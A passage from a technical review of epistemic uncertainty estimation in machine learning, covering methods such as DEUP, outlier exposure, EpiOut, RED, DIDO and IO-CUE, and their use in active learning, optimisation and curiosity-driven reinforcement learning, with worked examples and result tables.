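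The test images were house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The table shows the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and loss on these images for two sizes of classifier (ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50). It also shows the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs. DUQ and DUE are methods that estimate uncertainty with a single network, and DUE also supplied DEUP's variance.

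| Method | Rank correlation, ResNet-18 | Rank correlation, ResNet-50 | AUROC, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.287 | 0.312 | 0.894 |
| DUQ | 0.376 | 0.399 | 0.927 |
| DUE | 0.378 | not reported | 0.929 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.381 | 0.401 | 0.933 |
| DEUP | 0.426 | 0.465 | 0.933 |

DEUP was no better than the ensemble at recognising house numbers, but it ranked them by loss more accurately. Training DEUP took about as much compute as training the ensemble.

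A high rank correlation on house numbers is useful only alongside a high AUROC, and DEUP achieved both. The loss on an object of no known class depends only on the classifier's outputs, so a developer who knew that every image was a house number could calculate each loss exactly and rank the images perfectly. The same calculation would be useless on familiar photographs, because it gives the highest scores when the classifier is confident, which is usually when it is right.

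Lahlou and colleagues then varied the error predictor's inputs. With the image alone, the correlation on the smaller classifier was 0.352, lower than with the DUE variance used directly. With density and variance it was 0.419. Adding the marker raised it to 0.426, while adding the image instead lowered it to 0.382. An error predictor given the image can learn what the hidden classes look like, which probably does not help with house numbers.

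The density results suggest that the predictor learned something useful from the recorded errors. Density used directly as a score had a correlation of 0.305, while an error predictor given only density and the marker reached 0.403. The marker is the same for every house number, so this predictor could only use density to rank them. If it had learned only that rarer images have larger losses, its ranking would have been the same as density's, so it must have learned a more complicated relation from the losses on hidden classes.

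These comparisons varied the inputs but not the source of the errors. The researchers did not train the same error predictor on ordinary held-out photographs, so the experiment shows that errors on hidden classes are useful, but not that they are more useful than in-distribution errors.

The team also tested the estimates on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 kinds of distortion. For every distortion, DEUP's estimates correlated better with the true loss than those of the other methods. This test is useful because a distorted photograph of a truck still shows a truck, so its loss can be computed as usual, and because DEUP was trained to handle missing classes, not blur or noise.

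### Labels instead of errors

A simpler approach is to collect unrelated images and train the classifier to be unsure about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) called this outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. For a classifier with K classes, they add a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = average over familiar images of −log f_y(x) + λ · average over outliers of −(1/K) Σₖ log fₖ(x)

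Here f_y(x) is the probability of the correct class, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The added term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With two classes, the term is 0.69 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 2.31 for 0.99 and 0.01. The method changes the main predictor, so developers can use it in this form only if they can retrain their model.

Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales introduced in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), use outliers to separate uncertainty about ambiguous images from uncertainty about unfamiliar ones. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible class probabilities. It is trained to output a narrow distribution on familiar images and a flat one on outliers. An ambiguous but familiar image should then produce a narrow distribution around equal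 probabilities, while an unfamiliar image should produce a flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues showed that it is hard to learn such distributions from outcomes alone. Prior networks avoid this difficulty because the developers supply the target distributions, but the network's uncertainty about unfamiliar images then depends on which images the developers chose as outliers.

Neither method measures errors, so both lose information whenever the model can be right about an unfamiliar input. In the calibration tests by Tomani and colleagues, one classifier was still right on 57% of photographs under the strongest brightness distortion. If every such photograph is labelled "uncertain", an estimator cannot learn which 43% the classifier got wrong. Recorded losses might let it. The label can even be backwards, as it would have been for the NIH classifiers, which separated diseased from healthy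 patients better in Hanoi than on their own data. It also gives the estimator no information about mistakes on familiar inputs.

When an object belongs to no known class, much less information is lost, because any confident answer is wrong. Developers can also use very large collections of outliers, because nobody has to work out the right answer for each one. Outlier labels are therefore better suited to systems that must reject such objects than to systems that must judge blurred or badly exposed pictures of familiar ones.

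### Synthetic points around the training data

Developers who have no outliers can generate some. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2020) adds random noise to the training inputs and trains a Bayesian network to give wide output distributions at the resulting points. Das, Umlauft and colleagues (2020) object in *Deep Learning based Uncertainty Decomposition for Real-time Control* that some of the noisy points can land among the real data, which trains the network to give high uncertainty for familiar inputs.

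Their own method, EpiOut, adds an output to the main network that estimates epistemic uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. It creates the training data for this output as follows:

1. Generate n random points around each training input. Place them closer where the main network's prediction changes steeply, because there a training example is informative about a smaller neighbourhood.
2. Measure the distance from each random point to the nearest training input.
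3. If there are N training inputs, take the N random points with the smallest distances, replace each with its nearest training input, and label these "certain".
4. Label all the other random points "uncertain", and train the new output to tell the two groups apart.

With 200 training inputs and n = 3, this produces 600 points, of which 200 become "certain" and 400 "uncertain". The replacement in the third step reduces the overlap between the groups.

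Das and colleagues wanted estimates fast enough to control a robot up to 1,000 times a second. EpiOut needs only one pass through the network and was typically about ten times as fast as dropout or a Bayesian network, which have to average many predictions. The researchers also compared the estimates of four methods by a standardised log loss (lower is better), after scaling EpiOut's output to suit the training data. EpiOut narrowly had the lowest loss on two of three datasets. On the third, a sine curve with a gap in the data, a Gaussian process did much better (−3.69 against EpiOut's −0.08).

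EpiOut doesn't use the model's errors, so it cannot detect misspecification. The straight line fitted to x² between 0 and 1 is wrong by 1/6 at x = 0, but EpiOut would label a training input there "certain". Misspecification can also affect where the random points go, because EpiOut uses the fitted model's slope in place of the unknown true slope. If the model is too flat, the points spread too far and EpiOut treats too wide an area as known.

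EpiOut also relies on the hypothesis that points near the boundary of the training data are enough to teach a network about everything beyond it. Das and colleagues cite classification studies that support this. In *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) are more sceptical. Citing earlier work, they say that related methods, which make ensembles disagree on synthetic points, fail to generalise to all the OOD data a model may meet. They add that ordinary distance between inputs, which EpiOut uses, generally means little in high dimensions. The largest problem in the EpiOut comparison had 21 input variables, whereas even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072.

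De Mathelin and colleagues prefer to use no errors or outliers at all. Ensembles disagree too little on unfamiliar inputs, they argue, because standard training keeps the weights of all the networks small and so explores only some of the networks that fit the data. Their method learns a probability distribution over weights by minimising

average training loss − λ · entropy of the weight distribution

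The entropy term spreads the weights as widely as the training data allow, so networks that agree on familiar inputs can differ elsewhere. The method ranked in the top three in every configuration of an OOD detection benchmark with more than thirty competitors. But it assumes that some available network is close to the truth, the assumption DEUP was designed to avoid.

They also point out a problem with using ID data to choose between estimators. On a one-dimensional curve, four methods gave almost the same uncertainty where there was training data and very different uncertainty elsewhere, so all four would have scored about equally on held-out familiar examples.

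### Estimators trained only on familiar data

Some researchers report that an estimator trained only on familiar data can still react to unfamiliar inputs. This reaction has to come from something other than the recorded errors, and its source differs by method.

*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, by Qiu and Miikkulainen, presents RED, a method whose uncertainty about an input depends on the input's distance from the training examples. RED gives each training example a target of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong. A Gaussian process then learns the difference between this target and the classifier's highest class probability. If the classifier is 95% confident about an image, but similar training images had an average difference of −0.3, RED lowers the score to 0.65. If there are no similar training images, the predicted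 difference is about zero and the score stays near 0.95, but the variance of the Gaussian process is high.

The score and the variance are therefore useful for different things. The score was the best of eight methods at detecting ordinary mistakes, with an average rank of 1.39 across 125 small datasets. The variance was better at detecting random OOD inputs, beating the score on 100 of the 125 datasets and losing on 11. It also beat the classifier's confidence at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, with an average precision of 86.3% against 83.0%. The OOD warning came from the Gaussian process's built-in sensitivity to distance, and RED's learning from errors did not carry over to distant inputs.

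Yu, Franchi and colleagues (2023), in *Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression*, rely on a count of evidence. Their method, DIDO, sorts the main predictor's errors on its training data by size and divides them into K equally large groups. This prevents a few huge errors from dominating. A second network learns which group each input belongs to, and outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each group. The epistemic uncertainty is

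u = K / Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

With eight groups, the uncertainty u is 1 when there is no evidence and 8/(8 + 72) = 0.1 when there are 72 units of evidence in total. Yu and colleagues expect unfamiliar inputs to produce little evidence and therefore high uncertainty.

The number u is low when the network has strong evidence that an input belongs to the group with the largest errors, so it does not estimate error. DIDO predicts error size with a separate estimator that learns from the same training errors. The table compares u and this estimator with an ensemble, for a model that estimates age from photographs of faces. The values are AUROCs for telling other images from faces.

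| Unfamiliar images | DIDO | Error-size estimator | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| House numbers | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pets | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Random noise | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

DIDO was almost perfect on CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, less reliable on random noise and little better than chance on pets. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network treats pets' features as evidence because they resemble those of human faces. In another test, a model trained to estimate distances in outdoor driving scenes received indoor scenes. DIDO recognised the indoor pixels with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.62 for an ensemble.

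DIDO's training loss includes the kind of penalty that Bengs and colleagues criticised, so the absolute values of u have no clear meaning even when the ranking is good. The training does not guarantee that an unfamiliar input will produce little evidence, and the results on pets show a case where it did not.

A third source of information is the prediction itself. Bramlage and Curio (2025), in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, studied a network that turns a photograph of a room into a depth map, which gives the distance at every pixel. Their uncertainty estimator, IO-CUE, receives both the photograph and the depth map. They argue that a failed depth map can look different from a successful one, so the estimator can detect the failure without access to the network's internals. A single number, such as an estimated age of 35, would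 provide far less information about whether the prediction failed.

IO-CUE was trained on 10% of the depth network's own training images, so it learned from in-sample errors. On ordinary test images, it still ranked errors better than an ensemble of five networks (a rank correlation of 0.53 against 0.40). But it did much worse than the ensemble on unfamiliar images. Its AUROC for telling mirror-image photographs from normal ones was 0.79, while the ensemble's was 0.97. The ensemble also did far better on outdoor street scenes.

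Their theory does not promise success with familiar data alone. It shows that a function exists with the form

s(x) = σ(x) + λ · d(f(x), M)

where σ(x) is the noise in the outcome, M is the set of predictions that the main predictor makes on familiar inputs, and d is the distance from that set. That such a function exists does not mean that training will find it. To learn it, they require "sufficiently diverse ID and OOD data".

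### From one artificial shift to another

Bramlage and Curio then trained IO-CUE again with random blurring and colour changes. It became much better at detecting both mirror-image photographs and street scenes, although neither shift resembles blur or a change of colour. In a separate experiment, training with mirror images raised the AUROC on street scenes from about 0.6 to 0.99 for a large estimator and from about 0.5 to 0.9 for a small one.

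This is the most direct recent evidence that artificial errors can prepare an estimator for other shifts, because the main predictor and the design of the estimator stayed the same. However, the depth network had trained on the original photographs but not on the altered ones, so the alterations also replaced in-sample errors with out-of-sample ones. Some of the improvement may come from using out-of-sample errors, in which case unaltered held-out photographs might have produced it too. The tests on altered and outdoor images also measured detection rather than how well the estimator ranked errors (a later section on benchmarks discusses the difference).

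Another of their experiments suggests why the learning carried over. They trained four depth networks, each on images with one kind of alteration, such as blurring or mirroring. They then gave IO-CUE, which had trained only on unaltered images, a clean photograph and the depth map that one of the networks had produced from an altered version of it. For each network, IO-CUE was least able to detect the alteration that the network had trained on. It was therefore responding partly to signs of failure in the depth map. But the estimated uncertainty also rose when they added noise to the photograph and kept the depth map from the clean version, by almost as much as when both changed. Bramlage and Curio interpret this as sensitivity to noise in the data. It also means an unusual photograph can raise the estimate even when the prediction is no worse.

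Other results are less encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding Gaussian noise to complex images, but training on them did not teach a classifier to recognise other anomalies. Valdenegro-Toro's 2026 textbook warns that detectors trained on any single collection of OOD data may also fail to recognise other anomalies. Gaussian noise did, however, help Tomani and colleagues calibrate classifiers for rotated and sheared images.

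The results may differ because the models learned different things from the noise. A calibrator receives only the classifier's scores, so it must learn how often the classifier is wrong at each score, and that relationship can hold under many shifts. A network trained on pixels labelled "uncertain" can succeed by recognising noise. DEUP fits this explanation, since it generalised better from density and variance than from images. However, these results come from different methods and tasks, and none of the studies varied the inputs and the kind of shift together.

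The developers of the X-ray program could follow DEUP's procedure by hiding one scanner model or one clinic at a time, training the classifier on the rest and recording its losses on the hidden patients. Those patients' X-rays already have labels, so the developers would learn from actual mistakes on real images and would not have to decide in advance what an unfamiliar X-ray looks like. This only works if the first hospital's data are varied enough to divide. If every image came from the same scanner, the developers would have to return to distortions or outliers.

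## Experiments with learners that choose their own data

Some learners use their uncertainty estimates to decide which data to collect next. In active learning, a model picks which unlabelled examples people should label. In sequential optimisation, it picks the next experiment in a search for the best design. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and it may try actions just to learn what they do. In each case, a bad uncertainty estimate affects the training data, which affects later estimates.

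### Three candidates for the next label

Suppose the developers of the X-ray program can pay radiologists to label one more batch of images, chosen from three kinds. Candidate A is a familiar kind with an error of 0.30, of which 0.25 is irreducible noise because the images are too blurred for anyone to read reliably. Candidate B is also familiar, and its error of 0.20 is entirely reducible. Candidate C comes from a new type of scanner. Its true error is 0.90, all reducible, but an estimator trained on in-distribution (ID) errors predicts 0.10 because its record contains no failures on such images.

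| What the estimator learned from | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID errors | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A |
| ID errors, minus noise | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | B |
| ID and unfamiliar errors, minus noise | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 | C |

Labels for A would barely help, since even a perfect model would only reduce the error there from 0.30 to 0.25. Subtracting the noise keeps the learner from requesting those labels but does not correct the estimate for C.

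However, C is a poor choice if no hospital ever buys the new scanner, because such images would then never occur in use. Suppose a batch of labels removes all the reducible error for one kind of image. If B makes up 10% of the images in deployment, labelling it lowers the average error by 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. Labelling C lowers it further only if C makes up more than 2.2% of the images. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls the general problem the curse of curiosity, in which an agent that tries to learn everything about its environment may spend its lifetime on irrelevant information. If most situations of some kind bring large losses, the agent should avoid them rather than learn exactly how they work.

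Two recent experiments are relevant to the choice between A and B. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) used a version of the ImageNet photographs with known exact epistemic uncertainty for every image. Choosing images by this quantity raised accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing them by the entropy of the model's predictions, which includes noise. It also needed 47.8% fewer labels to reach the same intermediate accuracy. These are the gains from subtracting noise perfectly, so real estimators will gain less.

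*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that the best choice also depends on which loss defines the uncertainty. Suppose two plausible models put the probability of disease at 0.60 and 0.99 for one image, and at 0.45 and 0.55 for another. The usual entropy formula gives much more disagreement for the first image (0.21 bits against 0.01). But both models would diagnose disease in the first image, and they give opposite diagnoses only for the second. A learner using a measure based on zero-one loss, which counts only wrong diagnoses, would therefore pick the second image to label. Learners using this measure needed the fewest labels on all the datasets shown.

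Labeling one input can also improve predictions at other inputs, so even a perfect estimate of excess risk at each input would not be an ideal guide to which inputs to label. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* treats active learning as a separate task for this reason (see the section on benchmarks).

### How DEUP records errors as it learns

DEUP normally needs labelled examples that the main predictor did not train on. A learner that pays for every label can't afford to set many aside, so Lahlou and colleagues use each new example first to test the model and then to train it:

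1. Train the main predictor on all the data collected so far.
2. Train the error predictor on the errors recorded so far.
3. Use both to choose the next input, and obtain its outcome.
4. Before retraining, record the main predictor's loss on the new example.
5. Add the example to the training data and start again.

The recorded error is out-of-sample. It is often out-of-distribution (OOD) as well, because a learner that looks for uncertain inputs tends to move away from the data it already has. The learner therefore records its errors on unfamiliar inputs without needing extra labels.

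These records go out of date. In the earlier example, the loss falls from 4 to 0.1 after retraining, but the record still contains the 4. An error predictor that is given only the input would keep sending the learner back to inputs where the model is already accurate.

DEUP's extra features (density, variance and the training-set marker) help because they change as the training data grow. Suppose the loss of 4 occurred at an input with a density of 0.01 and a variance of 0.5. After the learner collects data nearby, the density might be 0.2 and the variance 0.05. The old error is still valid evidence about inputs with low density and high variance, but this input no longer has those features, so its estimate can fall. The marker lets developers add in-sample errors to the record, from which the error predictor learns that uncertainty is low at the training points.

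A new example is out-of-sample for every earlier version of the model, not only the latest. Recording the error of every version would give 1,275 errors after 50 acquisitions, but the learner would have to store 50 models. Lahlou and colleagues record only the latest model's loss, which gives 50 errors.

At the start, the learner has not acquired any examples, so there are no errors to learn from. Lahlou and colleagues therefore use a form of cross-validation. They divide the starting data into several parts, train a temporary model on all but one, and record its losses on the part left out. In their optimisation experiments, they split the data into two random halves, treated one as in-sample and the other as out-of-sample, and then swapped them. Doing this twice gave four records for each point in the starting data.

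The split determines which errors the learner starts with. Hiding whole classes, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, produces OOD errors, while splitting the data into random halves produces ID errors. DEUP therefore began with ID errors in the optimisation experiments and added errors on less familiar inputs as the search continued.

### DEUP in optimisation and reinforcement learning

Sequential optimisation looks for the highest value of an unknown function in as few evaluations as possible. A common rule, expected improvement, treats the value at each input as normally distributed around the model's prediction and picks the input with the largest average gain over the best value so far.

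Suppose the best value so far is 1.0. An input with a prediction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has an expected improvement of 0.0004. Another with a prediction of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.04, so the learner tries that one. If the model had underestimated the second standard deviation as 0.1, the expected improvement would be practically zero, and the learner would keep searching near the peak it had already found.

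In Lahlou and colleagues' experiments, DEUP supplied the standard deviation. The first test function had one input and several local peaks. In each of 5 runs, each method started with 6 known points and made 50 more evaluations. DEUP was the only method that consistently found the highest peak. A Gaussian process often got stuck on a lower peak and did worse than picking inputs at random. Dropout and an ensemble of three networks also did badly, which Lahlou and colleagues attribute to training on in-sample data only. The comparison with the Gaussian process isn't fully controlled, because DEUP's main predictor was a neural network.

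In a closer comparison on the 10-dimensional Ackley function, both methods used a Gaussian process as the main predictor, with 20 starting points and 3 runs. DEUP consistently reached the global maximum, while the ordinary Gaussian process got stuck. DEUP's error predictor used only the variance, which worked better in this test than adding the input, as mentioned earlier. DEUP's advantage must therefore have come from converting variances into more realistic sizes of error.

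The researchers also added DEUP to TuRBO, a leading method that fits several local Gaussian processes instead of one global one. With a budget of 120 evaluations, the combination found higher values than TuRBO alone, especially when the function had many dimensions. Each result again comes from 3 runs. All the test functions were noise-free, so none of the experiments shows whether DEUP would avoid a candidate like A.

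For reinforcement learning, Lahlou and colleagues used CartPole, in which an agent must balance a pole on a moving cart. The agent's main network estimates the future reward from each action. A second network learned to predict the squared error of these estimates from the density of the current state in past experience, and the agent chose the action with the highest

estimated reward + κ · predicted error

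where κ sets how strongly it explores. Over 5 runs, this agent's performance approached the best possible faster than that of agents using random exploration, dropout or an ensemble.

In this experiment the errors were not strictly out-of-sample, since both networks trained on the same batches of past experience. Lahlou and colleagues argue that this matters less in reinforcement learning, because the targets are estimates that keep changing. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

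Each experiment had only three or five runs, and none compared the acquired errors with ordinary ID errors in an otherwise identical version of DEUP. The results suggest that learning from errors works better than relying on variance alone, but they do not show how much of the benefit came from using errors on unfamiliar data.

### Predicting loss from training errors

An earlier method used only in-sample errors. Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, attached a small network to several layers of the main one and trained the two together. The small network learned to predict the main network's loss on each training example. The learner then selected the 1,000 images with the highest predicted losses for labeling, retrained and repeated the process.

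Training losses shrink as the main network improves, so their scale keeps changing. When Yoo and Kweon trained the small network to match the losses directly, it did worse than existing active learning methods. They instead trained it to put pairs of examples in the right order. If example i has a larger loss than example j, and l̂ᵢ and l̂ⱼ are the predictions, the penalty is

max( 0, ξ − (l̂ᵢ − l̂ⱼ) )

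with the margin ξ set to 1. Predictions of 2.5 and 2.0 for the pair would have a penalty of 0.5, and predictions of 3.5 and 2.0 would have none.

The table shows the results after the last round of labelling. Core-set selection picks images that together represent the whole pool. The measures are accuracy for classification, mean average precision for object detection, and the percentage of correctly located body joints for human pose estimation.

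| Task | Random | Entropy | Core-set | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classification | 87.6 | 90.6 | 90.1 | 91.0 |
| Object detection | 71.2 | 72.2 | 71.7 | 73.4 |
| Human poses | 78.6 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

Predicted loss was the best method on all three tasks, though only slightly better than entropy at classification. It helped more on the other two, where the entropy of the outputs does not capture errors of position.

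Lahlou and colleagues object that this method captures only in-sample error, while an active learner needs to know where error on new data is large and reducible. Yet Yoo and Kweon's loss predictor correctly ranked 91% of pairs of CIFAR-10 test images by loss, so what it learned from training losses carried over to new images of the same kind. It was less accurate for pose estimation (about 75%) and object detection (about 70%). Training the predictor jointly with the main network may have helped, because the main network's losses are still informative early in training, before it has fitted its examples.

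The experiments contained no candidate like C, because the labelled images and the unlabelled pool came from the same dataset. The method also did not protect against candidates like A. When a predictor is trained only on the order of losses, its outputs are not on the scale of the loss, so developers cannot subtract an estimate of the noise from them.

Yoo and Kweon also note that their method ignores diversity. The 1,000 images with the highest predicted losses may be near-duplicates, which would make most of their labels redundant. To reduce this problem on CIFAR-10, they chose each batch from a random subset of 10,000 images instead of the whole pool.

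### Curiosity and the noisy TV

In reinforcement learning, the simplest way to use errors is to train a model to predict what the agent will observe after each action, and to give the agent a bonus equal to the model's error. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces this idea to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. As in DEUP, the error is measured on an observation the model has not yet trained on. This observation is often OOD because the bonus draws the agent towards the unfamiliar. Unlike DEUP, this method does not train a separate error predictor or subtract noise.

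In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested such agents in 54 simulated environments with no other reward. The agents still outscored a randomly acting agent in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the model represented the screen. In most games the player scores by reaching new situations, which the bonus also encourages. The researchers suggest that designers build games this way to guide human players.

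They then built a case in which curiosity fails. An agent had to find a goal in a nine-room maze. It never reached the goal when that was its only reward, but with a curiosity bonus it usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Since no model can predict the next channel, the bonus for changing it never ran out. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough time.

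This "noisy TV" is an extreme form of candidate A because all of its error is noise. Burda and colleagues add that a predictable environment can have the same effect if the model is too limited to learn it or the agent sees only part of it. More observations will not remove the error in either case. By Lahlou and colleagues' definition, error from a limited model is epistemic, while error from missing information is aleatoric, because even the best possible prediction from what the agent sees would still be wrong.

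One early remedy was to predict only the features of the scene that the agent can influence, so that it ignores a television that changes on its own. But as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains, this fails when the agent has a remote control, because its own actions then cause the noise. The paper's method, AMA, trains the model to predict the variance of each observation and subtracts the predicted variance from the squared error. The same correction changes the choice from A to B. Jiménez and colleagues found that such variance estimates can include the model's systematic errors as well as the noise, and AMA shares this weakness.

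### Novelty and disagreement

Another way to avoid noise is to measure errors on an artificial task that has none. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four causes of prediction error: too little similar data, randomness in the outcome, a model that is too limited or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best available model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output on the agent's observations, and its error is the bonus:

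bonus(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here f is the fixed network and f̂ the trained one. Since f(x) is deterministic and f̂ can represent f, the second and third causes of error disappear. The error is then large mainly where the agent has seen few similar observations. In a test on handwritten digits, f̂ trained mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples grew.

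RND did very well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that most earlier agents made little progress. Agents trained only on RND's exploration bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. The best agent trained on both the bonus and the game's reward often found 22.

The bonus measures novelty, though, not the main predictor's error. Candidate B would get a small bonus because it is familiar, even though the main predictor makes reducible errors there. C would get a large one even if the main predictor were right about it. The size of the bonus is also hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) notes that it doesn't correspond to a number of visits, and that how quickly it shrinks with repeated visits depends on training details. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026)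 replaces the single random network with a distribution of networks, and finds that this mattered for reliable exploration across environments.

Ensembles protect against noise in a different way. If several networks are each trained to predict the picture on a noisy television, they all come to predict the average picture, so their disagreement shrinks even though their errors do not. An agent that seeks disagreement should therefore eventually stop watching the television. The drawbacks are that this method requires training several models and misses any error that the models share.

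Disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers also has an upper limit. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) show in a position paper, *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, that the limit is log M for M equally weighted networks, or about 2.3 bits for five. Two inputs that are unfamiliar to very different degrees can therefore get similar scores. When they tested five networks trained on CIFAR-10, disagreement was not systematically higher on house numbers than on familiar photographs, so a learner that used disagreement to choose images would often have passed over the unfamiliar ones.

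### Rewarding progress

A learner can also look for places where its errors are falling. Watching a noisy television doesn't reduce its errors, so it earns no reward. Schmidhuber also proposed this in 1991. However, comparing a model's errors before and after each update takes a lot of computation, and the difference for a single observation is very noisy.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reduce both problems with an error predictor. It learns the expected error of the previous version of the model, and the reward is

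predicted log error of the previous model − actual log error of the current model

If the predicted error is 0.20 and the actual error is 0.10, the reward is log 2, or 0.69. If both are 0.20, the reward is zero. Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions including normally distributed noise, this reward is at least proportional to the information the model has gained. If the error of a single earlier model replaced the expected error, the reward could be negative even when the model had learned something.

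They compared the method with six others in MountainCar, where an agent controls a car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of possible positions and speeds that five of the methods explored, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Explored without noise | Explored with noise |
|---|---|---|
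| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus predicted variance (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error on features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced exploration the least for learning progress, but without noise the ensemble explored considerably more. Even with noise, learning progress led the ensemble by less than the standard deviation across its own runs (14.6 points). In a three-dimensional maze with 10 runs per condition, learning progress led in both noisy versions and was a close second without noise.

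Learning progress could be a poor guide to a candidate like C. On a first visit, an error predictor trained on familiar observations might predict an error of 0.10 when the actual error is 0.90. The formula then gives log(0.10/0.90) = −2.2, which penalizes exploring. This did not seem to be a serious problem in practice. When Hou and colleagues' agent entered a new region in Montezuma's Revenge, its reward rose sharply, perhaps because the model soon began to improve there.

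Bhaskara and Wang compare the current error with its eventual level instead of its previous one. They start from the total improvement on everything the agent has seen. Suppose the error on one observation falls from 0.9 to 0.5, then to 0.3 and finally to 0.2. The improvements of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 0.7, which is just the first error minus the last. The agent can therefore replace the whole sum with a single reward:

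current error − predicted final error

A second network, the critic, predicts the final error. It trains on the model's error on each observation, measured just after the model has updated on that observation. These in-sample errors are usually poor estimates of risk, but here they are needed only to measure how much error remains after learning. For A and B, an accurate critic would give rewards of 0.05 and 0.20. If the agent visited C and the critic predicted a final error of 0.10, the reward would be 0.80.

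The final error includes any misfit the model can never remove, so this method does not reward the agent for studying a curve its model cannot fit. Bhaskara and Wang see that as an efficient use of a limited model. Lahlou and colleagues would still count the misfit as epistemic uncertainty, but a learner that can add data but not change its model gains nothing from studying such a curve.

To test the method, Bhaskara and Wang built a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Every cell in one half of the grid had a fixed pattern, and the pixels in the other half changed at random on every visit. The agent started on the noisy side of the border and made 35,000 moves. The table shows the model's final error on the learnable half, averaged over 5 runs.

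| What the agent seeks | Final error |
|---|---|
| Large prediction errors | 7.11 |
| Novel patterns (RND) | 6.84 |
| Cells with few visits | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Novel positions (RND) | 2.22 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent that sought large errors soon spent all its time among the random patterns. RND did no better when its input was the patterns, because every random pattern is new. It avoided getting stuck there only when its input was the agent's position instead. One-step progress was too noisy a signal, and the agent that used it did worse than one that moved at random. The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 moves, long before the main model had learned the fixed patterns.

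The experiment isolates the effect of the reward well, since every agent used the same kind of model. But the researchers designed the grid around this one problem and did not test ensembles or Hou and colleagues' method on it. They have not yet tried their own method on anything as complex as a video game.

### Errors only where the learner looks

A learner that chooses its own data sees errors only on the inputs it chooses. If its estimator predicts too large an error for an input, the learner chooses that input, records a smaller error than expected and corrects the estimate. But it avoids inputs whose error is underestimated, so it never corrects those estimates. In the example, a learner whose estimator puts C at 0.10 keeps choosing B and similar inputs, so it never records the errors that would raise the estimate for C.

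Bhaskara and Wang describe the first half of this process as a self-correcting loop. If their critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the reward there stays high, so the agent keeps returning and the critic gets more data until its estimate is right. The loop does not correct overestimates. If the critic overestimates the noise in a learnable cell, the reward there falls, so the agent visits less often and the critic gets less data to correct its estimate.

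DEUP can have the same problem, because its record grows only through its own choices. Density and variance offer some protection. If the learner has found that errors tend to be large where data are sparse, it can give C a high estimate without having seen anything like it. This works only if C has low estimated density or high ensemble variance, and if an earlier choice led the learner to sparse regions.

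A more dependable remedy is to make some choices at random. Lahlou and colleagues' CartPole agent took a random action with a small probability at every step, and its first episodes had no uncertainty bonus. Yoo and Kweon's learner started with 1,000 randomly chosen images. The developers of the X-ray program could also choose some images at random. If images like C make up 5% of the unlabelled pool, a random sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

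Developers can also use the random images to estimate the program's error in deployment directly, by labeling a few dozen and keeping them out of training. The average error in the learner's record is a poor estimate of deployment error because the record over-represents cases the learner judged difficult. Reweighting can correct this if the developers know how likely the learner was to choose each image, but not for images it could never have chosen. The conformal guarantees for feedback covariate shift have the same limit.

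## Benchmarks: what different tests of epistemic uncertainty reward

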